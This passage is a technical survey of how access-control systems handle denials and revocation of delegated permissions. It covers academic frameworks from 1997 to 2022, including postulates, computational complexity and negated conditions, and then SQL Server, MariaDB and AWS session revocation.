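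If D is an administrator, a weak denial can therefore stop D from reading the table but not from managing other people's access to it. As the definitions stand, D might also get around the denial if D has the authority to issue strong grants. D could give a strong grant to a group that D belongs to, which would override the weak denial.

A strong denial would prevent that, but the model does not allow one against an administrator. Someone must first revoke D's administrative rights, and only the people who granted them can do so. If D received them from both B and C, B again needs C's cooperation. Someone must also decide what happens to the grants D has made. The researchers list cascading deletion, reassignment and refusing the revocation as options. For people like D, the 1999 model thus loses much of the advantage of suspending someone without changing anything else.

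A user can appear as the issuer of a grant or denial only while holding administrative rights on the table. If B loses these rights through a cascading revocation, B's denials disappear too, including the strong ones. Reassigning the denials to the revoker would preserve them.

Administrators can also use the 1999 model to reverse the closed policy by giving everyone a weak grant on a table and then using strong denials to exclude particular people. This is convenient for a table that almost everyone may read, but if an administrator forgets a denial, someone gets access who should not have it, which is the risk described in the 1975 principle. However, an owner can do this for one table and keep the closed policy for the others.

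### Deletion, reassignment and denial compared

Each case in the table below starts from the original seven grants among A to G. At time 90, B revokes D's permission with a cascade, revokes it without a cascade, or leaves the grants in place and denies D the permission under the 1997 rules.

| | Cascading deletion | Reassignment | Local denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Can read, through C | Can read, through C | Cannot read |
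| E | Cannot read | Can read, through B | Can read, through D |
| F | Can read, through D | Can read, through B and D | Can read, through D |
| G | Cannot read | Can read, through E | Can read, through E |
| Who can directly withdraw E's permission | Nobody needs to | B | Nobody until B lifts the denial, then D |
| Effect of C revoking D's permission with a cascade and A then granting it again | D can read again | D can read again | D still cannot read |
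| Restoring the original grants | B grants to D again, D to E, and E to G | B withdraws the grants in B's name with a cascade, which also deletes E's grant to G; then B grants to D again, D to E, and E to G | B lifts the denial |

B can also combine the last two operations by revoking D's permission without a cascade and then denying it to D. D loses access despite C's grant, while E, F and G keep theirs. B becomes the grantor of E's permission and can withdraw it without waiting for D. However, lifting the denial no longer restores the original catalogue, because D's grant to E is now recorded as B's.

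## Denials that reach a whole chain, 2001 to 2017

Under the 1997 rules, B's denial stopped only D, and B had to deny D's recipients one by one. A cascading deletion can reach them all at once, but it destroys the records. *Revocations – A Classification* (Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera, 2001) separated the choice between deleting and denying from the choice of how far the effect should spread.

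### The classification

They classified revocations along three dimensions. Propagation is whether a revocation affects only the target (local) or also the people who got the permission through the target (global). Dominance concerns grants that the target holds from other people. A weak revocation leaves those grants in place, while a strong one overrides any whose grantor depends on the revoker for their own authority. Resilience is whether later grants can restore the permission. They can after a deletion, if the grantor has the grant option, but a denial overrules them until someone withdraws it. The two options on each dimension give eight operations.

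Dominance aside, four combinations remain, and the 1997 model had three of them.

| | Affects only the target | Spreads down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes grants | Reassignment | Cascading deletion |
| Adds a denial | Local denial | Chain-wide denial (missing in 1997) |

In the 1997 model, a local denial of D left D's older grants valid because they predated the denial. The 2001 framework does not compare dates, so a grant works only if its grantor currently has a working chain to the owner. To preserve E's access after a local denial of D, the system copies D's grant to E into the revoker's name, as in reassignment, and keeps the original as an inactive record.

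A weak chain-wide denial needs no copies, which also makes it easy to reverse. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes an undo operation that only has to delete the denial itself. For the other kinds of denial, the system must also delete the extra records it created with the denial, so it has to label those records when it creates them.

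The 2001 framework has a separate right to deny, which Bertino and colleagues had only suggested in a footnote. Every grant has two yes-or-no fields, one for the right to grant the permission to others and one for the right to deny it. A can therefore give B either right without the other. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) notes that the 2001 definitions let a user who had only the right to deny give others access. It treats this as a mistake because it contradicts the explanations in the 2001 paper.

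Choosing among eight operations can be difficult. Cramer and colleagues wrote a formal description of all eight that a program can also search in reverse. An administrator specifies the desired result, such as D losing access and F keeping it, and the program lists the revocations that would produce it. They present this as a proof of concept and do not test it with administrators.

### How a chain-wide denial works

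*Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini, 2017) gives a small example, separate from the one with table T. A owns an object and has given B the right to deny access to it. C has the permission with the grant option, and at least one of the grants C received came from D. C has also granted the permission to E. B now issues a chain-wide denial to C.

1. The system records the denial, which is active because B's right to deny comes from A.
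2. All grants to C become inactive, including D's, although D did not agree to this.
3. C no longer has an active grant option, so C's grant to E becomes inactive too.

C loses access, and so does E unless E has another source. The system has deleted nothing.

The rule behind these steps can be stated as a definition. Let *denied(j)* mean that an active denial names user *j*, and consider only denials that override every grant to the person they name. Then

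$$active(i \to j) \iff \neg denied(j) \ \text{ and there is a chain } p_1 \to p_2 \to \dots \to p_n$$

$$\text{with } p_1 = owner,\quad p_n = i,\quad \neg denied(p_2), \dots, \neg denied(p_n)$$

where every grant in the chain carries the grant option. In the example, *denied(C)* is true, which makes every grant to C inactive and breaks the chain that C's grant to E needs.

If someone deletes B's denial, *denied(C)* becomes false. The grants to C and C's grant to E then satisfy the definition again, with their original grantors, and nobody has to reissue them. *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* (Aucher, Barker and colleagues, 2011) had already included this in a logical version of the 2001 framework, where removing a denial reactivates the permissions it had made inactive. Cramer and Casini define resilience as lasting until someone revokes the denial, but their formal framework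 only includes actions that grant or revoke permissions, and neither deletes a denial. A working system would need to add something like the 2014 undo operation.

### Whose grants the denial overrides

On table T, the effect of a chain-wide denial depends heavily on dominance. D has the permission from both B and C, and C did not get it from B. Hagström and colleagues left open whether grants or denials should win a conflict, and considered systems of both kinds. Cramer, Ambrossio and van Hertum (2015), in *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation*, made this part of each revocation instead, with three levels:

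- A **weak** revocation overrides only the revoker's own grants to the target.
- A **predecessor** revocation also overrides grants from people whose authority comes only through the revoker. This is what "strong" meant in 2001.
- A **strong** revocation, in the new sense, overrides every grant to the target.

The table applies each level to the original seven grants.

| Who issues a chain-wide denial to D | Weak | Predecessor | Strong |
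|---|---|---|---|
| B | Nobody loses access | Nobody loses access | D, E, F and G lose access |
| A | Nobody loses access | D, E, F and G lose access | D, E, F and G lose access |

B's weak or predecessor denial has no effect because C's grant still supports D's permission. C's grant also supports everything D has granted, since the framework does not take dates into account. A's weak denial has no effect because A never granted D the permission directly. A's predecessor denial works because both B and C got their authority from A.

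The predecessor level gives B more power if C depends on B. In an example from *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2016), B has granted the permission to C and D, and C has also granted it to D. C received the permission only from B, so B's denial of D overrides both grants to D, and D's grant to E becomes inactive. This level matches the intuition that people nearer the owner should have priority, but it can be computationally hard to apply.

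A strong chain-wide denial would let B stop D, F and everyone F has shared the table with, without knowing who they are, which B could not do in the 1997 model. But it would also stop E and G, who may have done nothing wrong. F would keep access if A, B or C had also granted F the permission directly, because the denial affects only D and the chains through D.

### Results that depend on who acts first

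Cramer and Casini found several faults in the 2001 framework and consider some of them security risks, because users can end up with access that the revocation should have removed.

One fault is that the order of two unrelated actions can change the result. Suppose A has granted a permission to both B and C. B is about to grant the same permission to C, while A is about to remove B's permission with a strong global deletion, in the 2001 sense of "strong". C keeps the permission from A if A acts first, but loses it entirely, including A's grant, if B acts first.

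This happens because a strong global deletion overrides grants to everyone down the chain. After B's grant, C is part of B's chain, so the system deletes every grant to C whose grantor depends on A. The 2001 definition counts A as depending on A, so this includes A's own grant. C loses the permission because B also granted it, though A had no complaint about C. With a weak global deletion, C would have kept access in both cases. Only A has granted B the permission, and Cramer and Casini argue that weak and strong deletions should differ only if someone else has too.

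A similar problem affects local denials. Using the names from table T but leaving out C, suppose A grants the permission to B, B to D, and D to E. B is about to delete its grant to D, and A is about to issue a strong local denial to D. If A acts first, the system copies D's grant to E with A as the grantor, and E keeps access even after B deletes the grant to D. If B acts first, E loses access, and the system has no grant from D to copy when A issues the denial.

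Hagström and colleagues intended a deletion to leave no trace of the deleted grant. But when A acts first, E's access remains as a trace of B's grant to D. This is more worrying than C losing access, because C can ask for the permission again, whereas nobody may notice that E still has a permission whose original basis is gone.

### Weak denials and deletions without a record

Cramer and Casini also argue that a denial cannot be both weak and resilient. If B's denial of D is weak, it does not override C's grants, so C can grant D access at any time and the denial does not last. The 2001 framework nevertheless includes weak denials, which Hagström and colleagues justified as a way to suspend a permission temporarily.

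Cramer and Casini prefer to delete only the grant to the target in a temporary revocation and keep the target's own grants in the catalogue. If B was D's only grantor, deleting B's grant to D makes D's grant to E and E's grant to G inactive. B can reactivate both by granting D the permission again.

This is less destructive than System R's cascade, which also deletes the later grants. But B cannot restore only D's access. If C grants D the permission two years later, for an unrelated project and with the grant option, E and G also regain access, though nobody has considered whether they should still have it. The 1997 connection rule prevents this, because it does not let such grants stay in the catalogue.

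Strong deletions have a different problem. Suppose A grants B a permission and gives C the right to perform strong revocations. C uses that right to delete A's grant to B. Later A realizes that C cannot be trusted and revokes that right. B still has no access, because the catalogue contains no record of A's grant or of C's deletion. Someone has to remember that B used to have the permission, and then grant it again.

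Had C issued a denial instead, A's grant would still be in the catalogue and could become active once C's denial stopped applying. Cramer and Casini therefore allow deletion only for weak revocations, in which people remove grants they made themselves. Anyone who overrides another person's grant must do so with a denial. To replace strong deletions, they use a non-resilient denial, which makes existing grants inactive but gives way to later ones. This leaves ten operations:

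- weak deletions, either local or global (two operations)
- predecessor and strong denials, each local or global and each resilient or non-resilient (eight operations)

### When the issuer of a denial loses authority

In the 2001 framework, denials are always active. Hagström and colleagues did not want anyone to gain access because of a revocation, but they allowed a revocation to delete a denial, which can give someone access.

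Suppose A gives D the right to read table T and gives B the right to deny, and B denies D in a system where denials take priority. A then decides that B should not have the right to deny. If A deletes that right, the system also deletes B's denial, and D can read the table again. If A instead denies B the right, B's denial remains active and D still cannot read the table. The result for D therefore depends on how A takes the right away from B.

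Under Cramer and Casini's rule, a strong denial becomes inactive if its issuer loses the right to deny. This right is independent of the rights to read the table and to grant access. B can therefore lose the permission and the grant option in a cascade while B's denial of D remains in force, which was not possible in the 1997 model.

A predecessor denial requires only that its issuer hold the grant option, so it lapses when the issuer loses that option. Nobody gains access when this happens, because the denial affects only chains that pass through its issuer, and those chains break at the same moment.

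Which rule is better depends partly on why A takes away B's right to deny. Suppose B confused D with someone else and denied D by mistake. If B notices, B can withdraw the denial, provided the system has an undo operation. If B does not notice, and A later takes away the right to deny because B is careless, the 2017 rule readmits D immediately. Under a rule that kept the denial active, D would be locked out until someone found the mistake.

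But even a careless administrator is sometimes right. B may have denied 20 people, 18 of them for good reasons, and under the 2017 rule all 20 denials lapse together. A would first have to go through the list and issue new denials to the 18. If the denials stayed active, A would instead have to look for the two mistakes. If the table contains sensitive data, leaving two people locked out for a while is probably safer than readmitting 18 who should be denied.

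The case for lapsing is stronger if B is dishonest and has been disrupting colleagues' work by denying them access. If B's denials outlast B's authority, A can stop B from issuing more but has to remove the existing ones separately. Under the 2017 rule, A cancels them all by revoking B's right to deny. The rule is still risky if B excluded some people for good reasons, because those people would benefit from discrediting B.

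Cramer and Casini consider it desirable that people regain access when the issuer of a denial loses the right to deny. This is convincing if the issuer, B, loses that right because A no longer trusts B's decisions, but much less so if B is retiring.

Two users with the right to deny may try to take that right away from each other. In the 1997 model, the first to act wins. In Cramer and Casini's framework, such circular denials can leave it undecided which records are active. Undecided records count as inactive, so both users lose the disputed right until somebody resolves the conflict.

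### Four postulates

To avoid replacing these faults with new ones, Cramer and Casini stated requirements, which they call postulates, and checked each framework against them. They took this method from social choice theory and belief revision. Griffiths and Wade's 1976 criterion was a requirement of the same general kind.

- **Locality:** A local revocation changes nobody's access except the target's.
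- **Resilience Indifference:** Immediately after a revocation, the same people have access whether or not it was resilient. The difference appears only when someone makes a later grant.
- **Access from Revocation:** No revocation gives anyone access, unless it takes away somebody's right to deny.
- **Timing Indifference:** Swapping two consecutive actions changes nothing, unless the order is supposed to matter. It can matter for a local revocation, which preserves only what the target has already granted, and for a non-resilient one, which gives way to later grants.

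If *F(H)* is the set of people with access after a history *H*, and *r* is a revocation added at the end, the first and third postulates have a short form. For a local revocation *r* with target *j*, Locality requires

$$F(H, r) \cup \{j\} = F(H) \cup \{j\}$$

and for any revocation *r* of something other than the right to deny, Access from Revocation requires

$$F(H, r) \subseteq F(H)$$

Cramer and Casini built their own framework in three stages. The first has only global revocations and two kinds of resilient denial, the second adds non-resilient denials, and the third adds local revocations.

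| Framework | Locality | Resilience Indifference | Access from Revocation | Timing Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, grants take priority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2001, denials take priority | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for global revocations |
| 2017, first stage | Nothing to test | Nothing to test | Yes | Yes |
| 2017, second stage | Nothing to test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
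| 2017, final stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2001 framework fails Resilience Indifference when denials take priority, because of the case where A removes B's right to deny. It fails Timing Indifference because of the case where C loses A's grant.

Cramer and Casini also cite the local denial of D as a failure of Timing Indifference, and say that the 2015 framework fails for the same reason. Their formal postulate does not cover that example, because it makes an exception when a non-resilient revocation and another action have the same target. But the criticism still holds, because the order of actions also affects the result in a slightly longer chain, where the targets differ and the postulate applies. Suppose A granted the permission to B, B to D, D to E, and E to G. A issues a strong local denial to E, and B deletes its grant to D. If A acts first, the system copies E's grant to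 G into A's name and G keeps access. If B acts first, G loses access.

Timing Indifference also has a drawback. Under a resilient chain-wide denial, the system must treat a grant D makes after the denial like one D made before it, so it records the later grant as inactive and activates it if the denial stops applying. A suspended user could therefore prepare grants that take effect when the suspension ends, whereas in the 1997 model D's attempts would fail. Cramer and Casini do not discuss this, but they say their four postulates are not meant to express everything people expect from revocation. An administrator might reasonably want another postulate that prevents users from preparing grants while suspended.

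### Shields and bridges

The second and third stages of Cramer and Casini's 2017 framework each needed a new mechanism. Later grants must override non-resilient denials, so the system has to record which came first. The 2015 framework timestamped every record, but the 2017 framework stores only the ordering information that affects access. It does this with a **shield**, which links a grant to an earlier non-resilient denial and prevents that denial from making the grant inactive.

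In the example with B, C, D and E, suppose B's strong denial of C is non-resilient and D then grants C access again. The system records the new grant with a shield against B's denial, and C regains access. E does not regain it, because D's new grant lacks the grant option. If B's denial had been resilient, the system would not have created a shield, and C would have remained without access.

Local revocations use a bridge, a stand-in for the target in the grant chains. When B issues a local denial to C, the system creates a bridge and copies to it every grant and denial that C has received or issued. C loses access, but E keeps the access C granted because a copy of that grant now comes from the bridge. The bridge works only while B's denial is active, and it cannot make grants or denials of its own.

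This removes the fault in the longer chain, where A locally denies E and B deletes the grant to D. If A acts first, the bridge replaces E between D and G. The bridge still depends on D, so G loses access when B deletes the grant to D. G also loses access if B acts first. In the older frameworks, the order mattered because the system had connected G directly to A and no longer recorded that G's permission depended on B and D.

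Bridges also avoid the misleading grantor names that reassignment creates. But reassignment gives E a grantor who can withdraw the permission. With a bridge, E has no such grantor, so someone has to issue a denial or break the chain further up to stop E.

Cramer and Casini prove in a longer version of their paper that the final framework satisfies all four postulates. For Locality, they show that every chain through the target has a matching chain through the bridge, and vice versa, so nobody except the target gains or loses access.

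The same argument applies when the revoked permission is the right to deny, which helps in the case of the retiring administrator. If A uses a local revocation to take away B's right to deny, the bridge keeps B's denials in force, so D stays out even though B can no longer deny anyone. If A later finds that B was dishonest, A can issue a global denial of B's right to deny. The global denial also applies to the bridge, so B's old denials lapse.

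## The cost of deciding access under conflicting denials, 2002 to 2022

A system with denials has to work out who has access whenever someone makes a request or changes the catalogue. How long this takes depends mainly on which denials override which grants.

If every denial overrides every grant to the person it names, the check is quick. The 1997 prototype only had to look for an unblocked grant. With chain-wide denials, the system must also confirm that the grantor has a working chain of grants from the owner. It can do this by ignoring denied users and following the remaining grants outward from the owner. On table T, if B denies D, the search starts at the owner, A, reaches B and C, and ends there because they have granted the permission only to D. The search follows each grant at most once, and 100 users can form at most 9,900 pairs of grantor and recipient.

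### Priority for earlier grantors

The quick rule, under which denials always win, gives a lot of power to anyone who can issue them. In *Resolving Conflicts in Authorization Delegations* (2002), Ruan and Varadharajan describe a company chairman who creates a file and lets the executive committee read and share it. The committee members authorize managers, who share the file with their teams. Under this rule, a manager can lock out the committee member who authorized them, or even the chairman. Ruan and Varadharajan feared that people would stop delegating if they could lose control this way.

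In this model, a grantor's records take priority over those of anyone whose authority came from that grantor, directly or through others. Nobody can grant or deny a permission to someone their own authority came from. On table T, B authorized D and D authorized F, so F cannot deny B.

Suppose B replaces its grant to D with a denial, while C's grant to D remains. Neither B nor C got the permission from the other, so neither is the earlier grantor and the system needs another rule. It can give precedence to denials for confidential objects and to grants for less sensitive ones. A can also settle the conflict by issuing D a grant or denial that overrides both records.

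The calculation has two steps. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of users in one and with the square in the other, so 100 users require roughly a million operations plus 10,000. The system only checks whether any path leads from one grantor to the other, which keeps the calculation fast but can exclude too many people. For example, if B denies F, the denial overrides D's grant to F because D got the permission from B. F loses access even though D also got the permission from C, who has no objection to F.

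### Three definitions of the same denial

Under the 2001 framework, F keeps access in this case because D does not depend on B. In 2016, Cramer and colleagues found three definitions of a chain-wide predecessor denial in the literature and judged two of them insecure.

- **2001:** B's denial of F overrides D's grant unless D has a chain from the owner that avoids B. The chain counts even if another denial has made it inactive.
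- **2011:** Aucher and colleagues count only chains that no denial has broken.
- **2015:** Cramer and colleagues give F access only if F has a good chain, in which nobody has denied anyone who comes later.

In symbols, a good chain is a sequence of users $v_0, \dots, v_n$ with

$$v_0 = owner,\qquad v_i \to v_{i+1} \text{ is a grant for each } i < n,$$

$$\text{and } v_i \text{ has not denied } v_j \text{ whenever } i < j$$

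Every grant except the last must also carry the grant option. The definitions give different results on table T, where F's only grant comes from D.

| Denials | F's access, 2001 | F's access, 2011 | F's access, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B denies F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A denies C, then B denies F | Yes | No | No |
| B and C both deny F | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second case, A's denial breaks the chain through C, so D's permission depends entirely on B. Under the 2001 definition, the broken chain still counts and B's denial has no effect.

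Cramer and colleagues use the third case to show that both older definitions are insecure. Each of F's two chains contains someone who tried to keep F out, B on one and C on the other. But the older definitions treat each denial separately. D has the permission from both B and C, so it does not depend on either one alone. Each denial therefore fails because of the other chain, and F can read the table.

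The criticism is convincing. Neither B nor C alone should be able to exclude F, since the other might have good reasons to let F in. Once both have objected, only D still wants F to have access, and all of D's authority comes from B and C.

### Why the safe definition is hard to compute

A system can decide access under either older definition in time proportional to the square of the number of users. Cramer and colleagues proved that deciding access under the 2015 definition is NP-complete.

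NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Here the proof is a good chain, which the system can check by looking for denials between its members. An NP-complete problem is among the hardest in NP, because a quick method for solving it would solve every other NP problem quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

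Finding the chain is hard under the safe definition. An ordinary search only has to record which users it has reached, but this one must also track the route to each user, because a chain that went through B cannot continue to anyone B has denied. Two routes at each of 20 successive points give more than a million possible chains.

To prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general, Cramer and colleagues translate a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT into a question about access. 3-SAT asks whether the variables in a formula can be made true or false so that every clause contains at least one true part. Their example has two clauses:

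$$(a_1 \lor a_2 \lor a_3) \land (\neg a_1 \lor a_2 \lor \neg a_3)$$

They turn the formula into grants and denials as follows.

1. Each variable becomes two users, one for "true" and one for "false". Every chain from the owner must pass through one user from each pair, so it represents a choice of values.
2. Each clause becomes three users, one for each part. The chain must then pass through one of the three for every clause.
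3. Each user from the first step denies the clause users that contradict their value. For example, the user for "$a_1$ is true" denies the one for "$\neg a_1$".

The last user in the graph has access only if some choice of values makes the whole formula true. In the example, setting all three variables to true works, because the chain can pass through $a_1$ in the first clause and $a_2$ in the second. This graph has 16 users, and in general the graph needs at most ten users per clause, plus two more overall. A fast way to decide access would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

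The result concerns the worst case, and the graphs in the proof are artificial. Cramer and colleagues do not measure how long the check takes on real permissions, which may be much easier to check. However, someone with enough accounts and the right to grant and deny could build a difficult graph to slow the system down.

If the grants contain no cycles, deciding access is the same as the graph theory problem of finding a path that avoids forbidden pairs. Each denial of someone further down the chain creates a pair, and the path may contain at most one member of it. Kováč (2011), in *Complexity of the path avoiding forbidden pairs problem revisited*, studied which patterns of pairs make the problem easier. When the users are ordered so that every grant points forward, the problem can be solved quickly if no two pairs partly overlap, meaning that no pair starts inside another and ends outside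 it. Administrators who issue denials independently are unlikely to follow such a pattern.

A small number of deniers is more realistic. *Kernel Bounds for Path and Cycle Problems* (2011) shows that finding a shortest path of this kind remains manageable if every forbidden pair includes at least one of a few users. If the grants contain no circles, the system could try each combination of deniers that the chain might include, leaving out the other deniers and everyone the included ones have denied. With ten deniers besides the owner, this would take at most 1,024 ordinary searches, but with 30 it could take more than a billion.

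### Shorter chains and strict hierarchies

Cramer and colleagues also propose two restrictions that guarantee a faster check. The first limits every chain to *m* users, including the owner and the person requesting access. The system can then try every possible sequence of that length, which takes time $O(n^m)$ for *n* users.

With 100 users and *m* = 3, there are a million sequences, which would take one second to check at a million per second. With *m* = 6, there are a trillion, which would take more than 11 days. Much of this work is unnecessary, because the algorithm also tries sequences that start or end with the wrong person. Fixing both ends leaves about 100 sequences for *m* = 3 and 100 million for *m* = 6, which would take about 100 seconds. A search that follows only actual grants would usually take less time.

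The limit must be the same for the whole system, since owners might set their own limits arbitrarily high. A low limit also rules out ordinary delegation. With *m* = 3, D could not share table T with anyone, because the chain from A through B to D already contains three users. G's chain contains five users and would exceed the limit.

The second restriction arranges users in a rooted tree, like a company in which everyone except the chief executive has exactly one boss. Only a direct boss can grant someone a permission, but anyone higher up the same line can deny it. Cramer and colleagues allow this difference because a denial may be urgent and the direct boss may be away.

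Each user then has only one possible chain. The system checks that every grant in the chain exists and that no user in it has denied anyone further down, which takes time proportional to the square of the chain's length. A chain of six users has 15 pairs to check, however many other people the company employs.

The tree removes the kind of disagreement that made the problem hard, because every chain to F passes through everyone above F. A denial from any of them is therefore enough to exclude F. But a tree cannot represent D, who holds grants on table T from both B and C, or an AI subagent shared by two other agents.

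### Sending denials to the owner

For organizations that cannot accept these limits, Cramer and colleagues suggest treating denials by anyone other than the owner as temporary. If B finds a reason to distrust F, B can deny F at once and report the reason to A, the owner. If A agrees, A issues a denial. Either way, the system then removes B's. As a result, all denials come from the owner most of the time.

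Denials from the owner are easy to process because the owner is on every chain. The system keeps a list of users with access and stores one good chain for each. When the owner denies someone, the system finds the stored chains that include that user and looks for replacements. In the worst case, this takes time proportional to the cube of the number of users, or about a million steps for 100 users. The system can usually finish before the next request.

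A denial from anyone else may still require a slow calculation. Cramer and colleagues suggest using a program for problems like 3-SAT and dealing first with the person requesting access. If the program takes too long, that person may have to wait until A decides about the denial.

The published procedure also needs a correction. When someone with access grants the permission to a user who lacks it, the procedure adds the recipient to the list without checking whether A has denied them, so a later grant would undo A's denial.

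Replacing B's denial with A's also blocks F everywhere, instead of only on chains through B. This is appropriate if F has stolen data. But if F has finished a project for B and is still working for C, A's denial would keep F from work that C wants done. Cramer and colleagues assume that a good reason for distrust should convince the owner too, but a denial can have reasons other than distrust.

### What denials can express

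Grants alone cannot express an exception that takes effect when someone objects. Ambrossio (2017), in *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control*, describes a professor who wants to let a doctoral student use a resource unless the student's postdoctoral supervisor denies access. In most logics for access control, a new statement can never reduce what people are allowed to do. The professor's policy needs a logic in which the student's permission can be inferred from the absence of a denial and no longer holds if the supervisor later issues one.

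An administrator can also write an exception as a negated condition instead of an explicit denial. *On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations in Access Control Models* (Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran, 2022) compares the two. For example, to let employees use a personnel website except while on leave, an administrator can write one rule that permits access to anyone who is an employee and not on leave, or permit all employees and add a second rule that denies anyone on leave.

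Iyer and colleagues proved that permissions with "not" conditions can express every policy that deny rules can, but not the reverse. Their counterexample has three conditions and permits access when exactly one or all three hold. Suppose the system refuses access by default and denials override permissions:

1. Someone who meets only the first condition must have access, so there must be a rule that permits anyone who meets it.
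2. Someone who meets the first two conditions must not have access, so a deny rule must apply to them.
3. That deny rule also applies to someone who meets all three conditions, who should have access.

The deny rule cannot exempt that person, because its conditions cannot contain "not". Iyer and colleagues show that changing the default or letting permissions override denials does not help either.

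The comparison is therefore between two ways of writing exceptions, and it does not show that grants can do the same without either of them. With only positive conditions and no denials, meeting an additional condition could never take away anyone's access, so even the rule about employees on leave could not be written.

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that deny rules may still be easier to manage, but they call for studies of how administrators cope with each kind. Where denials override permissions, replacing a new deny rule with "not" conditions means rewriting every existing permission. A single administrator can do that, but delegated permissions belong to different grantors. To exclude D from table T this way, B would have to add a condition to C's grant, which only C can change.

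## Denials in databases and cloud services, 1998 to 2026

Microsoft SQL Server has had a separate command for denials, DENY, since version 7.0, which InformIT's *The Evolution of SQL Server* dates to 1998. DENY is meant to prevent a user or role from accessing an object, even if other grants allow it. DevX's *Using Roles Properly* counted the command among that version's improvements, but warned that permissions become hard to follow once users have more than two or three roles.

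### Which grants a SQL Server denial overrides

Microsoft's *DENY (Transact-SQL)* gives denials precedence over all permissions, except those of an object's owner and of the server's administrators. Microsoft also publishes the steps of the permission check, which come down to these:

1. Allow the request if the user is a server administrator or the database's built-in owner account.
2. Allow it if "ownership chaining" applies.
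3. Collect all grants and denials to the user and the user's roles and groups, both on the object and on whatever contains it. Refuse the request if any of them denies the permission.
4. Allow the request if at least one of them grants the permission.

The second step comes before SQL Server looks for denials. When a view and the table behind it have the same owner, as they often do, SQL Server checks only whether the user may read the view. If A denies D the right to read table T, but D may read a view of T that A also owns, D can still see everything the view shows. Under the 1997 model of Bertino and colleagues, a denial on a table also covered every view built on it.

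Columns are another exception. If A denies D the right to read T and then grants D the right to read one column, D can read that column. If A issues the grant first, the later denial on the table deletes it. Microsoft calls the exception an inconsistency that it keeps for compatibility with older software. Microsoft's *DENY Object Permissions (Transact-SQL)* adds that servers with the Common Criteria compliance security setting behave differently.

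A SQL Server denial can also be removed by accident. According to Microsoft's *GRANT (Transact-SQL)*, granting a permission on an object removes any denial of that permission on the same object, so the denial is not resilient in the terms of the 2001 classification. Microsoft states no exception for grants from people who did not issue the denial, so a colleague unaware of A's denial may be able to restore D's access. Preventing such mistakes was one of the main purposes of denials in the 1997 model.

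A denial at a higher level does survive a later grant. If A denies D the right to read anything in the schema (a named collection of tables) that contains T, D still cannot read T after a later grant on T. But D also loses access to every other table in the schema. A more precise method would be to create a role for excluded users, deny that role the right to read T, and add D to the role. A personal grant to D should leave the role's denial in place, and the access check fails for anyone who has a role with a denial.

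SQL Server is stricter than the 1997 model about who may issue denials. The issuer needs CONTROL, a permission with roughly the powers of an owner, not just the grant option. On table T, this rule would stop F from locking out B, which the 1997 model allowed, but it would also stop B from excluding D without asking A. The 2001 framework let A give B the right to deny without the right to grant, but SQL Server does not, because CONTROL includes both.

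### CASCADE

The CASCADE option extends a denial to everyone who received the permission from the denied user. SQL Server requires it if the denied user has the grant option.

On table T, D has the grant option and has authorized E and F, so A cannot deny the permission to D alone. A has to include CASCADE in the command, which denies the permission to E and F as well. If D has only moved to another department, D's former colleagues would lose their access. A can repair this by granting the permission to E and F directly, which removes the new denials. The result resembles reassigning D's grants to A, except that A has to do it by hand and E and F lose access in the meantime.

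G received the permission from E, not from D. Microsoft's two descriptions of CASCADE cover the people D authorized but don't mention anyone those people authorized in turn. An administrator who wants to exclude G should therefore check G's access separately.

CASCADE also differs from a chain-wide denial of D. If A had granted F the permission directly, a chain-wide denial would let F keep access. SQL Server's CASCADE, as Microsoft describes it, denies the permission to F personally, so F would lose access despite A's grant.

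In the 1997 model, lifting a denial restored all the grants it had blocked, but in SQL Server 7.0 it restored the user's access only if one of the user's groups or roles had the permission. A user who had held the permission only through a personal grant needed a new one, which made DENY poorly suited to short suspensions.

### Denials that a later grant cannot cancel

MariaDB, a relational database that began as an offshoot of MySQL, added its own DENY command in version 13.1. MariaDB's *DENY* describes a separate negative record that the server consults on every privilege check. Only REVOKE DENY is meant to lift the denial, and the order of the grant and the denial doesn't matter. This design is much closer to the 1997 model.

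| | 1997 model | SQL Server | MariaDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a later grant on the same object restore access? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can issue a denial? | Anyone with the grant option | Anyone with CONTROL | Anyone with the permission and the grant option |
| Can the owner or top administrator lose access? | No | No | Yes |
| What happens to people the denied user authorized? | They keep access | They lose it too | They keep access, as there is no cascade option |

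In MariaDB, an administrator can deny a permission to PUBLIC, which stands for every account on the server, including the administrator's own. Nobody would then have the permission normally needed to lift the denial, so MariaDB lets anyone who can update its internal table of privileges lift it. If the administrator denies everyone the right to update tables, this no longer works. The only remedy is then to delete the record for PUBLIC directly, which also removes every other denial on PUBLIC.

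MariaDB's denials have a few gaps. The database name in a grant or denial can be a pattern, and only the most specific matching record counts. If an administrator denies Alice all databases whose names start with "h" and grants her the one called "hr", she can read "hr". Dropping a table deletes any denials on it. The command that clears all of an account's privileges also deletes the account's denials, so an administrator who runs it on D's account before issuing new grants removes the denials meant to keep D out.

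MariaDB users may struggle to find out why the server refuses their requests. The command that lists a user's permissions shows denials only to people who can read the server's internal database, so others see only their grants. Hiding denials may be sensible during an investigation, but it makes mistakes harder to report.

### Revoking sessions at Amazon Web Services

A database usually stores its grants and denials in one catalogue. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also issues credentials that users and programs hold themselves. A user or program that assumes a role receives temporary credentials for a session with that role's permissions. The session lasts an hour by default, and administrators can extend this to 12 hours.

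AWS describes an employee, John Doe, who starts a 12-hour session at 8 a.m. An administrator revokes his credentials in the company's login system at 9 a.m., but he can keep using AWS until 8 p.m. because the revocation does not end the session he started with them.

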